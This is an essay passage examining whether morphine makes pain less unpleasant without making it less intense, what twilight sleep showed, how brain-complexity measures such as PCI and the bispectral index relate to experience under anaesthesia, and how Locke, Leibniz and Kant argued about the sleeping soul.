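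### "It still hurts, but it doesn't bother me"

Patients on morphine sometimes say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, call this "morphine pain" and say that, anecdotally, emergency room staff often hear about it. They also admit that it makes a poor philosophical example, because the witnesses are "very, very high on morphine" and the effect is brief and hard to study ethically.

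The American anaesthetist Henry Beecher did much to make doctors take such reports seriously. As an army doctor in the Second World War, he noticed that many badly wounded soldiers didn't want pain relief. He concluded that suffering depends heavily on what an injury means to the person, and later argued that morphine works mainly by changing a patient's reaction to pain.

One of his reasons was that morphine clearly helped surgical patients but had small and inconsistent effects on pain in the laboratory. A volunteer with a hot lamp pointed at her arm knows she is safe, so she has little fear for morphine to remove. But many of these experiments measured how hot the lamp had to be before it started to hurt. Morphine might hardly change that threshold and still make strong pain much weaker.

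### Rating strength and unpleasantness separately

Later researchers asked people to rate separately how intense a pain was and how unpleasant it was. They often explain the difference by comparing pain to a radio, where how loud the music is differs from how much you dislike it.

*A psychophysical analysis of morphine analgesia* (Price, 1985) tested morphine in this way, using five-second bursts of heat at 45 to 51°C. The doses were 0.04 to 0.08 milligrams per kilogram, or roughly 3 to 6 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult. *Morphine differentially affects the sensory and affective pain ratings* (Kupers, Adriaensen and colleagues, 1991) gave a much larger dose, about 21 milligrams for an adult of the same weight, to 20 people with chronic pain. Fourteen had pain from damage to their nerves, brain or spinal cord; the other six had pain with no known cause. Each patient received both morphine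 and a placebo, without knowing which was which.

Price, Harkins and colleagues (1986) gave fentanyl to people with low back pain and had them rate both their back pain and the pain from bursts of heat (*A simultaneous comparison of Fentanyl's analgesic effects on experimental and clinical pain*).

| Study | Drug, per kilogram | Pain | Intensity | Unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Morphine, 0.04 and 0.06 mg | Heat | No reliable fall | Fell |
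| Price | Morphine, 0.08 mg | Heat | Fell | Fell |
| Kupers and colleagues | Morphine, 0.3 mg | Nerve damage | No fall found | Fell |
| Kupers and colleagues | Morphine, 0.3 mg | Unknown cause | No fall found | No fall found |
| Price and colleagues | Fentanyl, 0.8 and 1.1 µg | Heat | Fell | Fell about as much |
| Price and colleagues | Fentanyl, 0.8 and 1.1 µg | Back pain | Fell | Fell more |

The first and third rows match what patients say. However, a statistically significant fall in one rating but not the other doesn't show that the drug affected the two differently. Suppose unpleasantness falls by 12 points and intensity by 8, each with a standard error of 5. Only the first fall is significant, but the difference between them is 4 points, which could easily be chance. This is a particular worry for Kupers's experiment, whose groups had only six to eight people.

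Even if morphine does reduce unpleasantness more than intensity, it might not act on unpleasantness directly. Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 100 and that unpleasantness equals intensity squared, divided by 100. If a drug lowers intensity from 60 to 50, unpleasantness falls from 36 to 25. The pain is 17 per cent less intense but 31 per cent less unpleasant, even though the drug acted directly only on intensity. The patient might well say that the pain was much the same but bothered her a lot less.

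Price and colleagues concluded from the fentanyl results that opioids make pain less unpleasant mainly by making it less intense, although they allowed that the drugs might have some additional effect on the emotions that come with a patient's own pain.

Other evidence shows that opioids weaken the sensation. In Price's morphine experiment, a dose of 0.08 milligrams per kilogram reduced the intensity of both the sharp first pain and the slower second pain that follow a brief pulse of heat. When pulses come more often than about once every three seconds, the second pain normally builds up, and morphine was especially good at preventing this.

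Kupers's results are harder to explain this way, because a far larger dose didn't seem to change the pain's intensity. The type of pain may matter. If brain damage causes the pain, blocking signals in the spinal cord may do little to reduce it, leaving only morphine's effects on emotion. This would less easily explain the results in patients whose nerve damage was outside the brain and spinal cord.

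Animal studies are also mixed on whether morphine reduces the unpleasantness of pain more than the sensation. Oswell, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits*, found that morphine reduced mice's emotional and motivated reactions to pain after a nerve injury but didn't affect their reflexes or their ability to detect a stimulus. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2009), in *Morphine modulation of pain processing in medial and lateral pain pathways*, recorded from four brain areas in rats, two associated with the sensation of pain and two with its emotional side. Morphine weakened responses to painful heat in all four.

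Some recent trials report only a single pain rating, so they can't show whether the drug made the pain feel weaker or just less awful. In *Opioid analgesia alters corticospinal coupling along the descending pain system*, for example, ratings of heat pain fell by 30.3 per cent in volunteers given the opioid remifentanil and by 1.8 per cent in those given salt water.

So morphine doesn't generally reduce the unpleasantness of pain while leaving its intensity unchanged. Low doses may reduce unpleasantness more than intensity, but larger doses often reduce both. Some patients may feel their pain as strongly as before and not mind it, but the averages don't show how many.

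### Drugged, but not happier

Perhaps patients stop minding their pain because the drug makes them happy. Eikemo, Meier and colleagues (2023) tested whether opioids make patients happy in *Opioid analgesic effects on subjective well-being in the operating theatre*, a study of 269 patients about to have day surgery. The patients rated how good and how anxious they felt just before an injection of remifentanil or oxycodone, and again a minute later.

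The patients felt the drug, rating their intoxication above 6 out of 10 on average. Their anxiety fell a little, from 3.4 to 3.0 on remifentanil and from 3.2 to 2.7 on oxycodone. But on average they didn't feel better. Ratings of feeling good fell from 6.9 to 6.4 on remifentanil. On oxycodone, one patient in three felt better than before. Across both drugs, only 14 of the 80 patients who had never taken an opioid felt better.

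The study had no placebo group, and a minute on an operating table is not typical of a day on a ward. But the patients knew they were getting pain medication, which should have made them more likely to report an improvement. Laboratory results are similar. Eikemo and colleagues mention that Beecher himself reported in 1955 that morphine and heroin made healthy men feel worse.

*The μ-opioid receptor agonist remifentanil induces acute dysphoria* (2010) reports that remifentanil roughly halved the intensity of the pain that 21 healthy men felt from heat, but their scores for discontent nearly doubled. This is almost the opposite of the patient who feels the same pain but no longer minds it.

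Other studies have found that opioids improve mood. Neuroscience News' *Short-term use of opioids increases subjective pleasure* reports Finnish research in which remifentanil increased pleasure and weakened negative emotions. Opioids may also improve mood more in people who are already in pain than in healthy volunteers. In *The effects of analgesics on mood in patients with pain*, patients' moods improved after opioids, but their scores for euphoria barely changed, so they may simply have been relieved that their pain had eased.

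### Twilight sleep

In the early twentieth century, some obstetricians gave women in labour both morphine and scopolamine, a drug that causes drowsiness, confusion and loss of memory. They called the result twilight sleep. Carl Gauss and Bernhardt Krönig made it famous at their clinic in Freiburg, and by 1914 American women were campaigning for it.

The first injection usually contained both drugs, and later ones often contained only scopolamine. Gauss tested the woman's memory to decide when to give more. He might show her an object, show it to her again half an hour later, and give another dose if she remembered it.

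Many mothers woke with no memory of the birth and said it had been painless. The staff often thought otherwise. Some of the women screamed and thrashed during contractions, and hospitals sometimes padded their beds, covered their eyes or plugged their ears.

A mother who said "I felt nothing" might have had little pain, had pain that she didn't mind, been too confused to make sense of it, or suffered badly and forgotten. Screaming is evidence that she wasn't calm, though a confused person can cry out without being in much pain. Morphine probably gave some relief early on, but in a long labour a single dose would have worn off.

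Telling these cases apart would have required asking her during a contraction how strong the pain was, how much she minded it and where she was, then asking the next day what she remembered. Gauss tested only memory. He could use the result to predict whether she would be able to complain of the pain afterwards, and twilight sleep succeeded by that measure.

### Whether pain has to be unpleasant

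The patient who doesn't mind her pain is also a problem for the ordinary idea of pain. Dennett (1978) discusses reports like hers in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*. According to a University of Oxford article, such reports seem to contradict two common beliefs, that pain is something we mind and that we know when we are in pain.

Suppose the patient sincerely says, "I'm in terrible pain, but I don't mind it." Then it can't be true both that we always mind pain and that we can't be wrong about our own experience. Dennett concludes that our ordinary concept of pain is incoherent. He argues that no theory could make all our beliefs about pain true, so nobody could build a computer that had pain in the ordinary sense.

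He also reports that people given morphine when they are already in pain say they still feel the pain but don't mind it, while people given it beforehand say they feel no pain. Price's results don't fit this neatly, because at the lower doses people rated the bursts of heat after the drug about as intense as they had before it.

A less drastic response is that we normally, but not always, mind pain. Duval and Klein suggest something similar about pain asymbolia, in which brain damage leaves people unbothered by pain. Nearly all humans have kidneys, but someone on dialysis who has lost both is still human. Similarly, pain could normally be unpleasant, and an experience that isn't unpleasant could still be pain. This removes the contradiction, though Dennett could fairly reply that it does so by changing the concept of pain.

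Richard Hall argued in 1989 that pains are not necessarily unpleasant. Nikola Grahek developed the idea in his 2007 book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, separating feeling pain from its "painfulness". The cases he considers include morphine and two kinds of brain surgery, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. But Grahek thought that only asymbolia was a straightforward case of severe pain that isn't unpleasant at all.

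In *Pains that Don't Hurt*, Bain (2014) compares two explanations of asymbolia. Two imaginary people, Norm and Abe, each put a hand in scalding water and say that it is painful. Norm pulls his hand out and is furious with the experimenter. Abe, who has asymbolia, leaves his hand in and laughs. Grahek thinks Abe's pain lacks the part that makes pain unpleasant, like a security system that detects a burglar but doesn't sound the alarm. Colin Klein thinks Abe's pain is just as unpleasant as Norm's, but Abe doesn't respond to it because he has stopped caring about his body.

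Klein's explanation covers more of the evidence, because people with asymbolia also ignore threats that have nothing to do with pain. Several didn't flinch when doctors came at them with hammers and knives, and one was nearly run over by a lorry although he recognised its horn. But if Abe's pain is as unpleasant as ever, it is odd that he doesn't even wince and that patients like him report nothing unpleasant. Bain therefore combines the two views. He thinks pain is unpleasant when we experience damage to our bodies as bad, and that Abe can't experience it that way because he doesn't care about his body.

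Morphine seems to fit Grahek's account better. Price's participants rated the heat itself as less unpleasant, which they shouldn't have done if the pain's warning signal was as strong as ever (unless they took the question to be about how much they minded). A patient on an ordinary dose of morphine would also presumably still jump out of the way of a lorry, though Klein and Bain could say that she only cares a little less about her body. Duval and Klein also mention the broader possibility that people in such states are less engaged with their sensations in general. If so, morphine should also make people more indifferent to a cold draught or a warm bath.

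Hall and Klein argue that pains are at least partly commands, such as "take your weight off that ankle". Bain, in *The Imperative View of Pain*, objects that pain can't consist only of commands, partly because of cases like these. A patient who has pain but no urge to do anything about it seems to have the pain without the command. He also denies that a command could explain why pain is unpleasant, since an order to move your foot needn't be unpleasant.

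### Less conscious, or less bothered?

In *Differential effects of morphine on pain and temperature perception in human volunteers*, Morin, Duncan and colleagues (1999) applied heat and cold to people's faces with and without 0.08 milligrams of morphine per kilogram of body weight. Morphine changed how the painful stimuli hurt, but not how hot or cold they seemed. If morphine made people less conscious in general, we might expect all their sensations to fade. A larger dose might have dulled both the pain and the sense of temperature.

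A patient who no longer minds her pain has probably lost one quality of her experience, which is a change in contents. Similarly, people who get used to beer still taste the bitterness but no longer find it unpleasant, and nobody thinks that they are now less conscious of the taste. The patient isn't a borderline case either, since a pain that she can describe and rate is definitely an experience.

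Unpleasantness also fails Lee's threshold test for an amount of consciousness. Someone gazing happily at the sea may feel nothing unpleasant, but she is certainly conscious.

Some theories could still count the patient as less conscious. On an atomist theory, if the unpleasantness of her pain was a basic experience, she now has one fewer. But the same would be true of anyone whose toothache has just stopped, and the patient's relief might add a new experience. If attention partly constitutes consciousness, as Lopez Lopez suggests, the patient may be less conscious of her pain because her mind is on other things. She may also be more conscious of her visitors than she was before the injection, when she could think of nothing but her hip.

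Drowsiness complicates the evidence from morphine, because a sleepy person may mind a pain less just because she can't concentrate on it. Researchers could test this by giving some volunteers morphine and others midazolam, at doses that made them equally drowsy, and asking both groups to rate how unpleasant they found painful heat. If the heat became equally less unpleasant in both groups, drowsiness could explain the effect. If it became less unpleasant only in the morphine group, morphine would be doing something more specific than making people less awake.

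## Whether brain recordings measure an amount of consciousness

Researchers can record brain activity in a patient who can't press a button, squeeze a hand or remember anything afterwards. Several measures based on such recordings are high in alert people, low in anaesthetised people and intermediate in drowsy people. If one of these measures tracked experience, doctors could use it to find out how conscious a patient was without asking her. It might also provide the evidence for the amount reading that the experiments on behaviour and reports didn't.

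The leading candidate for such a measure is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). It grew out of the idea, which also underlies integrated information theory, that an experience is unified but differs in many specific ways from the other experiences a person could have. The brain areas behind an experience should therefore affect each other widely without all doing the same thing.

### From a magnetic pulse to a number

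Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, calculated the index in five steps:

1. A coil against the scalp gives off a brief magnetic pulse, which sets off activity in the cortex below it.
2. Sixty electrodes record the brain's response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers give 150 pulses or more and average the recordings, so that activity unrelated to the pulse mostly cancels out.
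3. From the average, they estimate which points in the cortex responded and when. They write 1 for each point and moment with a significant response and 0 for the rest, which produces a large grid of ones and zeros.
4. They measure how hard the grid is to compress, in the sense in which a computer compresses a file.
5. They adjust the result for the proportion of ones, since a grid that is nearly all zeros is easy to compress whatever its pattern.

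The score is low if the pulse activates only the area under the coil, because most of the grid is then zeros. It is also low if the pulse sends the same wave across the whole cortex, because the grid then has many ones but its rows are nearly identical. The score is high only when the response spreads widely and differs between areas. In one sleeping volunteer, nearly doubling the strength of the pulse spread the response from a small area to much of the cortex but raised the score only from 0.21 to 0.23.

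### Compressing a string by hand

Step 4 uses Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts how many new patterns turn up as you read through a string of digits. There are several versions. In one, you read from left to right and make a cut as soon as the digits since the last cut form a run that hasn't appeared earlier in the string. Here are three strings of twelve digits, with a dot at each cut:

- 000000000000 becomes 0 · 00000000000, which is 2 pieces.
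- 010101010101 becomes 0 · 1 · 0101010101, which is 3 pieces.
- 010011101000 becomes 0 · 1 · 00 · 11 · 101 · 000, which is 6 pieces.

In the second string, everything after the first two digits repeats what came two digits before, so we never cut again. In the third string, the third digit, 0, has already appeared, but 00 hasn't, so we cut one digit later. By the time we reach 101, both 1 and 10 have appeared, so that piece needs three digits.

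Researchers can also use the method without a pulse, on an ordinary EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp). They write 1 when the signal's strength is above its median and 0 when it is below. They then count the pieces and divide by the count for the same digits in random order. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015) found in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* that this measure of complexity falls under propofol.

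However, random noise is very hard to compress, so static from a detuned television would score higher than any brain recording. PCI largely avoids this problem by averaging the responses to many pulses. Noise isn't synchronised with the pulses, so averaging removes most of it.

### Scores from waking to anaesthesia

Casali's team calculated PCI for 32 healthy people and 20 with brain injuries.

| State | PCI |
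|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light propofol sedation | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep midazolam sedation | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |

The scores of alert and anaesthetised people don't overlap, even though the drugs work in different ways. The two locked-in patients were aware but could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down, and they scored as high as healthy people.

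Casali takes the intermediate scores as evidence that PCI is sensitive to graded changes in the level of consciousness. But the scores for light sedation came from only six volunteers, whom the researchers had classified by how hard they were to rouse. These volunteers responded only when someone called their name loudly or shook them. So the scores followed wakefulness, and could have done so without following experience. Reports of experience played almost no part. One volunteer scored 0.39 while falling asleep and 0.46 in REM sleep, and described a dream after waking from REM sleep.

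PCI also didn't change when alert volunteers closed their eyes. Closing your eyes removes most of what you see, so PCI can't simply measure how much a person is experiencing.

PCI also fails Lee's threshold test, because people whom Casali counts as unconscious scored up to 0.31 instead of zero. Under integrated information theory, they could have had a little experience left, but then they weren't unconscious. Alternatively, we could treat 0.31 as the cut-off, as *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* does. PCI would then be a yes-or-no test, and how far a score exceeded the cut-off needn't mean anything, just as a higher hormone concentration in a pregnancy test doesn't mean that a woman is more pregnant.

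### Three drugs and six dreamers

A more informative comparison is between people who are equally unresponsive but report different things afterwards. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (2015), Sarasso, Boly and colleagues gave each of 18 volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine until they no longer responded to anything.

| Drug | Average PCI awake | Average PCI unresponsive | Reported an experience |
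|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 of 6 |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0 of 6 |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 | 6 of 6 |

Under propofol, the brain's response to the magnetic pulse stayed near the coil. Under xenon, it spread across the cortex in a uniform wave, and under ketamine it looked much as it did when the volunteers were awake. One volunteer on xenon had the impression of having felt something just before waking, but couldn't say what.

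This is the best result in PCI's favour, because differences in responsiveness can't explain it. But only the people on ketamine dreamt, so, as Sikka and colleagues point out, it is hard to separate the effects of dreaming from those of the drug. Ketamine might keep the brain's responses complex for reasons unrelated to dreaming.

The lack of reports after propofol is also weaker evidence than it seems. None of the six volunteers reported an experience, but that result is compatible with a true reporting rate as high as 39 per cent. The volunteers also answered a few minutes after recovering. Sarasso and colleagues think it unlikely that all six forgot, since they were healthy and had taken only one drug, but propofol itself can impair memory.

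### Fifty-two awakenings in Oslo

The review *Consciousness and complexity* found 182 studies of how brain complexity relates to consciousness. Such research typically compares waking with sleep or anaesthesia. Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) instead compared moments within a single state, deep propofol sedation, in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures to capture*.

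Twenty volunteers counted aloud until they fell asleep as the propofol concentration rose. The researchers then adjusted the dose until only a loud call and a hard pinch of the shoulder muscle would wake them. The concentration needed for this ranged from 0.8 to 3 micrograms per millilitre.

In each round, the researchers gave up to 300 magnetic pulses over about ten minutes, recorded one minute of ordinary EEG, and woke the volunteer without stopping the propofol. They asked "What did you experience?" and then "Did you experience anything?" Fourteen volunteers went through three rounds, and the others one or two.

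Volunteers gave a report that counted as experience after 24 of the 52 awakenings, and reported no experience after five. The other 23 were uninformative because the volunteer didn't wake up properly, didn't answer or made no sense. Twelve awakenings produced vivid reports with scenes or a story, including one from a volunteer who described being "part of that wolf pack".

The table shows the average scores. The researchers used a version of PCI that counts how often the brain's response switches between states, so its scores are much larger than Casali's.

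| Condition | PCI (this version) | Lempel-Ziv complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, eyes open | – | 0.325 |
| Awake, eyes closed | 53.6 | 0.309 |
| Sedated, experience reported | 21.7 | 0.278 |
| Sedated, uninformative | 21.7 | 0.272 |
| Sedated, no experience reported | 27.3 | 0.270 |

Both measures were clearly lower under sedation than during wakefulness. Within sedation, neither varied reliably with what people reported, and PCI was, if anything, higher when they reported nothing.

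With only five negative cases, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Comparing 24 cases with five gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the scores. For Lempel-Ziv complexity, that is roughly half the drop from waking to sedation. The PCI comparison is weaker still, because only 35 of the sedation recordings were usable. It also averages over a ten-minute period that ended a minute before the awakening, and a dream may have been much shorter.

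If we believe the vivid reports, the positive cases alone show that people can have dreams with scenes and stories while their scores are in the range that researchers usually associate with unconsciousness. There is some reason to believe the reports, because the volunteers could repeat five words straight after waking and rarely made up an answer when asked about cities that didn't exist. Bajwa and colleagues conclude that low complexity alone isn't enough to call a state unconscious.

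This also affects how we should read Sarasso's results. The six volunteers on propofol may have been too deeply anaesthetised to dream, since they didn't respond even to strong stimulation. Or they may have dreamt, with a low PCI, and forgotten before anyone asked.

### Why the scores fall

The large drop in sedated people's scores is puzzling if most of those who can answer report an experience. Bajwa and colleagues suggest the experience may be degraded but not absent. Lempel-Ziv complexity also fell when alert volunteers closed their eyes, which would make sense if the measure tracked the richness of experience.

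But then richer dreams should have higher scores. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers woke people from non-REM sleep and found no robust link between Lempel-Ziv complexity and how varied or vivid their dreams were. It is also odd that deep sedation lowered the score only about twice as much as closing the eyes did. If the score measured an amount of consciousness, you would lose nearly half as much of it by closing your eyes as you would under deep sedation.

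The recordings showed no sign that sedated people alternate between dreaming and experiencing nothing. If they did, a lower average could instead reflect less frequent dreaming. PCI and Lempel-Ziv complexity are also only rough substitutes for Φ, and they may miss the kind of complexity that matters for experience.

The scores might also follow something else that sedation reduces, such as contact with the surroundings.

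### Losing the room and losing experience

Casey, Tanabe and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct EEG signatures differentiate unconsciousness and disconnection during anaesthesia and sleep*, tried to separate loss of contact with the surroundings from loss of experience. They repeatedly woke volunteers from dexmedetomidine or propofol sedation and from natural sleep, and used the last 20 seconds of EEG before each awakening to compare connected consciousness, disconnected consciousness and unconsciousness.

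Sikka and colleagues report that, with both drugs, disconnected people had more slow brain waves towards the front and middle of the cortex than connected people, and less fast activity in the temporal lobes and some other areas. Unconscious people had a lower ratio of fast to slow activity than disconnected people, mainly along the midline of the brain.

In *Evaluation of putative signatures of consciousness using specific definitions of responsiveness, connectedness* (2024), Casey's team used these recordings to test ten measures that other researchers had proposed as signs of consciousness. One measure, an estimate of information flow from the front of the brain to the back, fell when people were no longer aware of their surroundings, but it didn't distinguish dreaming from experiencing nothing. The most consistent signs of lost experience were the spectral exponent, which describes how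 steeply activity declines from slow waves to fast ones, and permutation entropy, which describes how unpredictably the signal rises and falls. But most of the measures that changed with experience also changed with connectedness.

The results for Lempel-Ziv complexity depended on the drug. With dexmedetomidine, it fell when people lost touch with the room and didn't fall reliably further when they had no experience. With propofol, it fell reliably only when they had no experience. So the same drop could mean a dream under dexmedetomidine and no experience under propofol. The propofol result also suggests that Bajwa and colleagues might have found a difference if more of their volunteers had reported no experience.

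Brain responses to magnetic pulses show a similar separation. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* reports that the pulses produced weaker alpha waves (8 to 12 hertz) in REM sleep and under ketamine than in waking. The response was instead weaker in faster waves (30 to 40 hertz) in non-REM sleep and under propofol. Repeated awakenings from non-REM sleep confirmed the pattern, so the drugs alone are less likely to explain it.

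The editorial *Electroencephalographic signatures of consciousness* (2024) describes the final transition to unconsciousness as further incremental changes in the complexity of the EEG. But these are changes in a brain signal, and experience might still stop all at once at some point during them.

Complexity can also rise without an animal waking up. In *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*, researchers gave anaesthetised rats a drug that mimics the chemical signal acetylcholine. The drug woke the rats when it was delivered to the prefrontal cortex but not the parietal cortex, yet complexity increased in both cases. This counts against complexity as a measure of wakefulness. It is weaker evidence about experience, because rats can't report whether they were dreaming.

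### The monitor in the operating theatre

Clinical studies are now testing PCI on unresponsive patients, according to *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand but require different types*. Anaesthetists already widely use a simpler measure, the bispectral index (BIS), which turns the EEG from the forehead into a number from 0 to 100. They usually aim for a reading between 40 and 60 during surgery.

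Giving ketamine to a patient who is already on propofol or an anaesthetic gas deepens her anaesthesia, but Chauhan and Khan report that her BIS may stay high or even rise instead of falling. The monitor's makers developed it mainly with drugs that slow the brain's activity, whereas ketamine produces a lot of fast activity. An anaesthetist who relied on the BIS might give her more anaesthetic than she needs.

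Muscle relaxants can cause the opposite error, which is more dangerous. In 2003 three researchers, including Messner, had themselves paralysed while fully awake. According to the blog post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, their lowest BIS readings ranged from 9 to 64. Schuller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with ten volunteers, who could communicate by moving a forearm isolated from the drug. Typical readings were 66 with one relaxant and 73 with another, and some volunteers' readings stayed below 60 for several minutes.

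*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* explains that the relaxants hadn't changed the volunteers' raw EEG, apart from removing the signals from muscles and eye movements. So BIS seems to give a normal waking reading only when there is muscle activity as well as an alert brain. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023), in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, played the same recordings to a different monitor and got much the same result. Paralysed patients most need a reliable monitor, because they can't move to show that they are awake.

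BIS readings don't reliably track dreaming either. Among the studies of surgical patients that Sikka and colleagues reviewed, four linked dreaming to lower readings and seven found no link. In the 2011 Turku experiment, volunteers on dexmedetomidine reported experiences more often at higher readings, while those on propofol tended to do so at lower ones.

### What a meter of experience would need

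To show that a measure follows experience, researchers would have to find that it changes with experience when the drug and dose stay the same. They should choose the scoring method in advance, and the people who classify the reports shouldn't know the scores.

The recording also has to coincide with the experience being measured. This is particularly hard for PCI, because 150 pulses two seconds apart take five minutes, and a dream can start and finish in that time. Bajwa and colleagues describe a sleep experiment in which only the response to pulses just before an awakening varied with what the sleeper reported.

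They would also need many more negative reports. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, they would need about 64 reports of each kind. At the Oslo rate of five clear negatives in 52 awakenings, getting 64 negatives would take around 670 awakenings. A higher dose might produce more negatives, but it would also leave more people unable to answer.

All this would only validate a test for whether someone is having an experience. A measure of degree would also have to distinguish between people who are all having experiences, and to validate it, researchers would need some other way to tell which of them was more conscious. It would be circular to say that a dreamer must be less conscious than a waking person because her PCI is lower.

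People had a similar difficulty with the first thermometers, but they could already feel that boiling water was hotter than tepid water. Once readings from different thermometers matched this rough ordering and each other, people could trust them over touch. Researchers could likewise start from reports of how detailed and vivid an experience was. Answers from patients who respond through an isolated forearm would be a useful further check, because these patients can respond during the recording.

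If a measure varied with those reports across several drugs, doctors would have good reason to use it on patients who can't answer. But it would measure detail or vividness, and we would need a theory such as atomism to treat it as a measure of how conscious someone is. Suppose the volunteer who dreamed of joining the wolf pack had the average PCI scores from the Oslo experiment, about 54 while lying awake with closed eyes and 22 during the dream. If PCI measured an amount of consciousness, the volunteer would have been less than half as conscious during the dream as while awake. Nothing in the report of the dream suggests that.

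## What the drug evidence shows about mind and body

People argued about what drowsiness and fainting reveal about the mind long before anyone could record brain activity. In the seventeenth century, the argument was about the soul. René Descartes held that the soul's essence is thinking, by which he meant any conscious mental activity. He concluded that the soul must keep thinking even in the deepest sleep, because it would stop existing if it stopped thinking.

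### The sleeping soul

John Locke disagreed with philosophers who held that the soul always thinks, writing in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1689) that "every drowsy nod shakes their doctrine". He treats thinking as something the soul does and says that it can stop, as motion in a body can. If a man woken from a sound sleep knows of nothing he was thinking, Locke asks, how could anyone else assure him that he was? Someone who simply assumed that watches think while they tick could prove in the same way that his watch had thought all night.

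Descartes's followers could say that the sleeper thinks and then forgets, but Locke found it hard to believe that most people spend hours every night thinking and can't recall any of it a moment later. He added that such thoughts would hardly belong to the waking person. He imagined Castor and Pollux sharing one soul, which thinks in each of them while the other sleeps. Since neither knows the other's thoughts, Locke thought they would be two persons. By the same reasoning, Socrates asleep and Socrates awake would be two persons if the sleeper had joys and pains that the waking man knew nothing about.

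Locke was too quick to dismiss the possibility that people have experiences in their sleep and forget them. People often report dreams when woken from sleep that looks dreamless, and surgical patients have answered questions with a hand squeeze and remembered nothing afterwards. This doesn't show that everyone is always having some experience, and Locke was right that anyone who claims that they are has to give evidence. He also said explicitly that he wasn't denying that a sleeping man has a soul, so his example of the drowsy nod counts only against the claim that the soul is always thinking.

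In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a long commentary on Locke's book, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argues that the soul is always active, but that we are unaware of most of its perceptions because they are too small, too numerous or too unvarying to stand out. He thinks that to hear the roar of the sea we must hear each little wave, since a hundred thousand nothings can't add up to something, although we would never notice one wave alone. He says that even a sound sleeper has some faint and confused sensation, because a noise could not wake her unless she first perceived its quiet beginning.

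In the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz argues that we keep perceiving even when we faint or fall into a stupor. He says we have many little perceptions in these states but can't tell them apart, as when we spin round until we are dizzy. When we come round, we notice our perceptions again, and he reasons that these must have come from earlier perceptions, just as a motion can come only from an earlier motion.

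Neither argument works unless one already shares Leibniz's view of the soul. Each wave must affect the ear, but the effect needn't be a perception. A kitchen scale that can't register less than a gram stays at zero when you drop one grain of rice on it, though it registers a cupful. And a patient's brain stays active under propofol, so that activity may be enough to cause her first experience on waking, without an earlier one. Leibniz would have objected that bodies can't act on souls, but few people now believe that.

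It is also unclear whether Leibniz's tiny perceptions are experiences. Jorgensen (2009), in *The Principle of Continuity and Leibniz's Theory of Consciousness*, argues that for Leibniz a perception is conscious if it is distinct enough. Since Leibniz thought that nature never makes leaps, the change from unconscious to conscious must pass through every degree in between. On this interpretation, a woman in a deep faint still perceives but may experience nothing. Locke could have accepted much of this, because he used "thinking" to mean something the thinker is aware of.

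Locke and Leibniz disagreed more clearly about forgetting. In answer to Locke's story of Castor and Pollux, Leibniz mentions Sleidan, who before he died reportedly forgot everything he knew, and denies that memory makes someone the same man. If Leibniz is right, the patient who signalled pain during surgery is the same person who later remembers none of it, so the pain was hers.

### A soul that fades

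In 1767 Moses Mendelssohn tried to prove that the soul can't die. Kant summarises the proof in *The Paralogisms of Pure Reason*, a chapter of his *Critique of Pure Reason*. Mendelssohn argued that the soul has no parts, so it can't fall apart as a body does. It also can't shrink little by little, because without parts it has nothing to lose. To stop existing, it would have to exist at one moment and not exist at another, with no time in between, and he thought this was impossible.

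Kant replied that a thing can have more or less of something without having parts. A point of light can grow dimmer even though its brightness isn't made up of smaller pieces, as a rod's length is. A simple soul might likewise lose its powers through infinitely many smaller degrees until nothing was left, a process Kant called "elanguescence". He thought that "consciousness itself has always a degree", and that some consciousness can be too slight for us to recall later.

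Kant's reply assumes that being "weakly conscious" means having a smaller amount of consciousness, a reading that Bayne, Hohwy and Owen reject. But Kant needed to show only that such fading was possible, because Mendelssohn claimed to have a proof. If an immaterial soul could fade to nothing, watching a patient fade under propofol doesn't show that she has no immaterial soul. Kant concluded that neither materialism nor its opposite could explain what the thinking self is.

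### From dose to brain process

Many people nonetheless feel that anaesthetics settle the matter. A few millilitres of propofol in a vein can take away a person's thoughts within a minute, which seems to show that her thoughts were something her brain was doing. We can set out the argument like this:

1. When the concentration of a drug in the brain changes, experience changes in regular ways.
2. The drug does this by changing brain processes.
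3. If changing brain processes changes experience in regular ways, then experience is a brain process.
4. So experience is a brain process.

The first premise is true, though the relationship is less simple than it suggests. In the Turku awakening study, men reported experiences about as often after one and a half times the original drug concentration as after the original concentration. The second premise is also well supported.

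The third claim is false. Turning a dimmer switch changes the light in a room smoothly and reliably, but the light isn't a process in the switch. We would expect such regular changes if brain processes caused experiences, and causes are usually different things from their effects.

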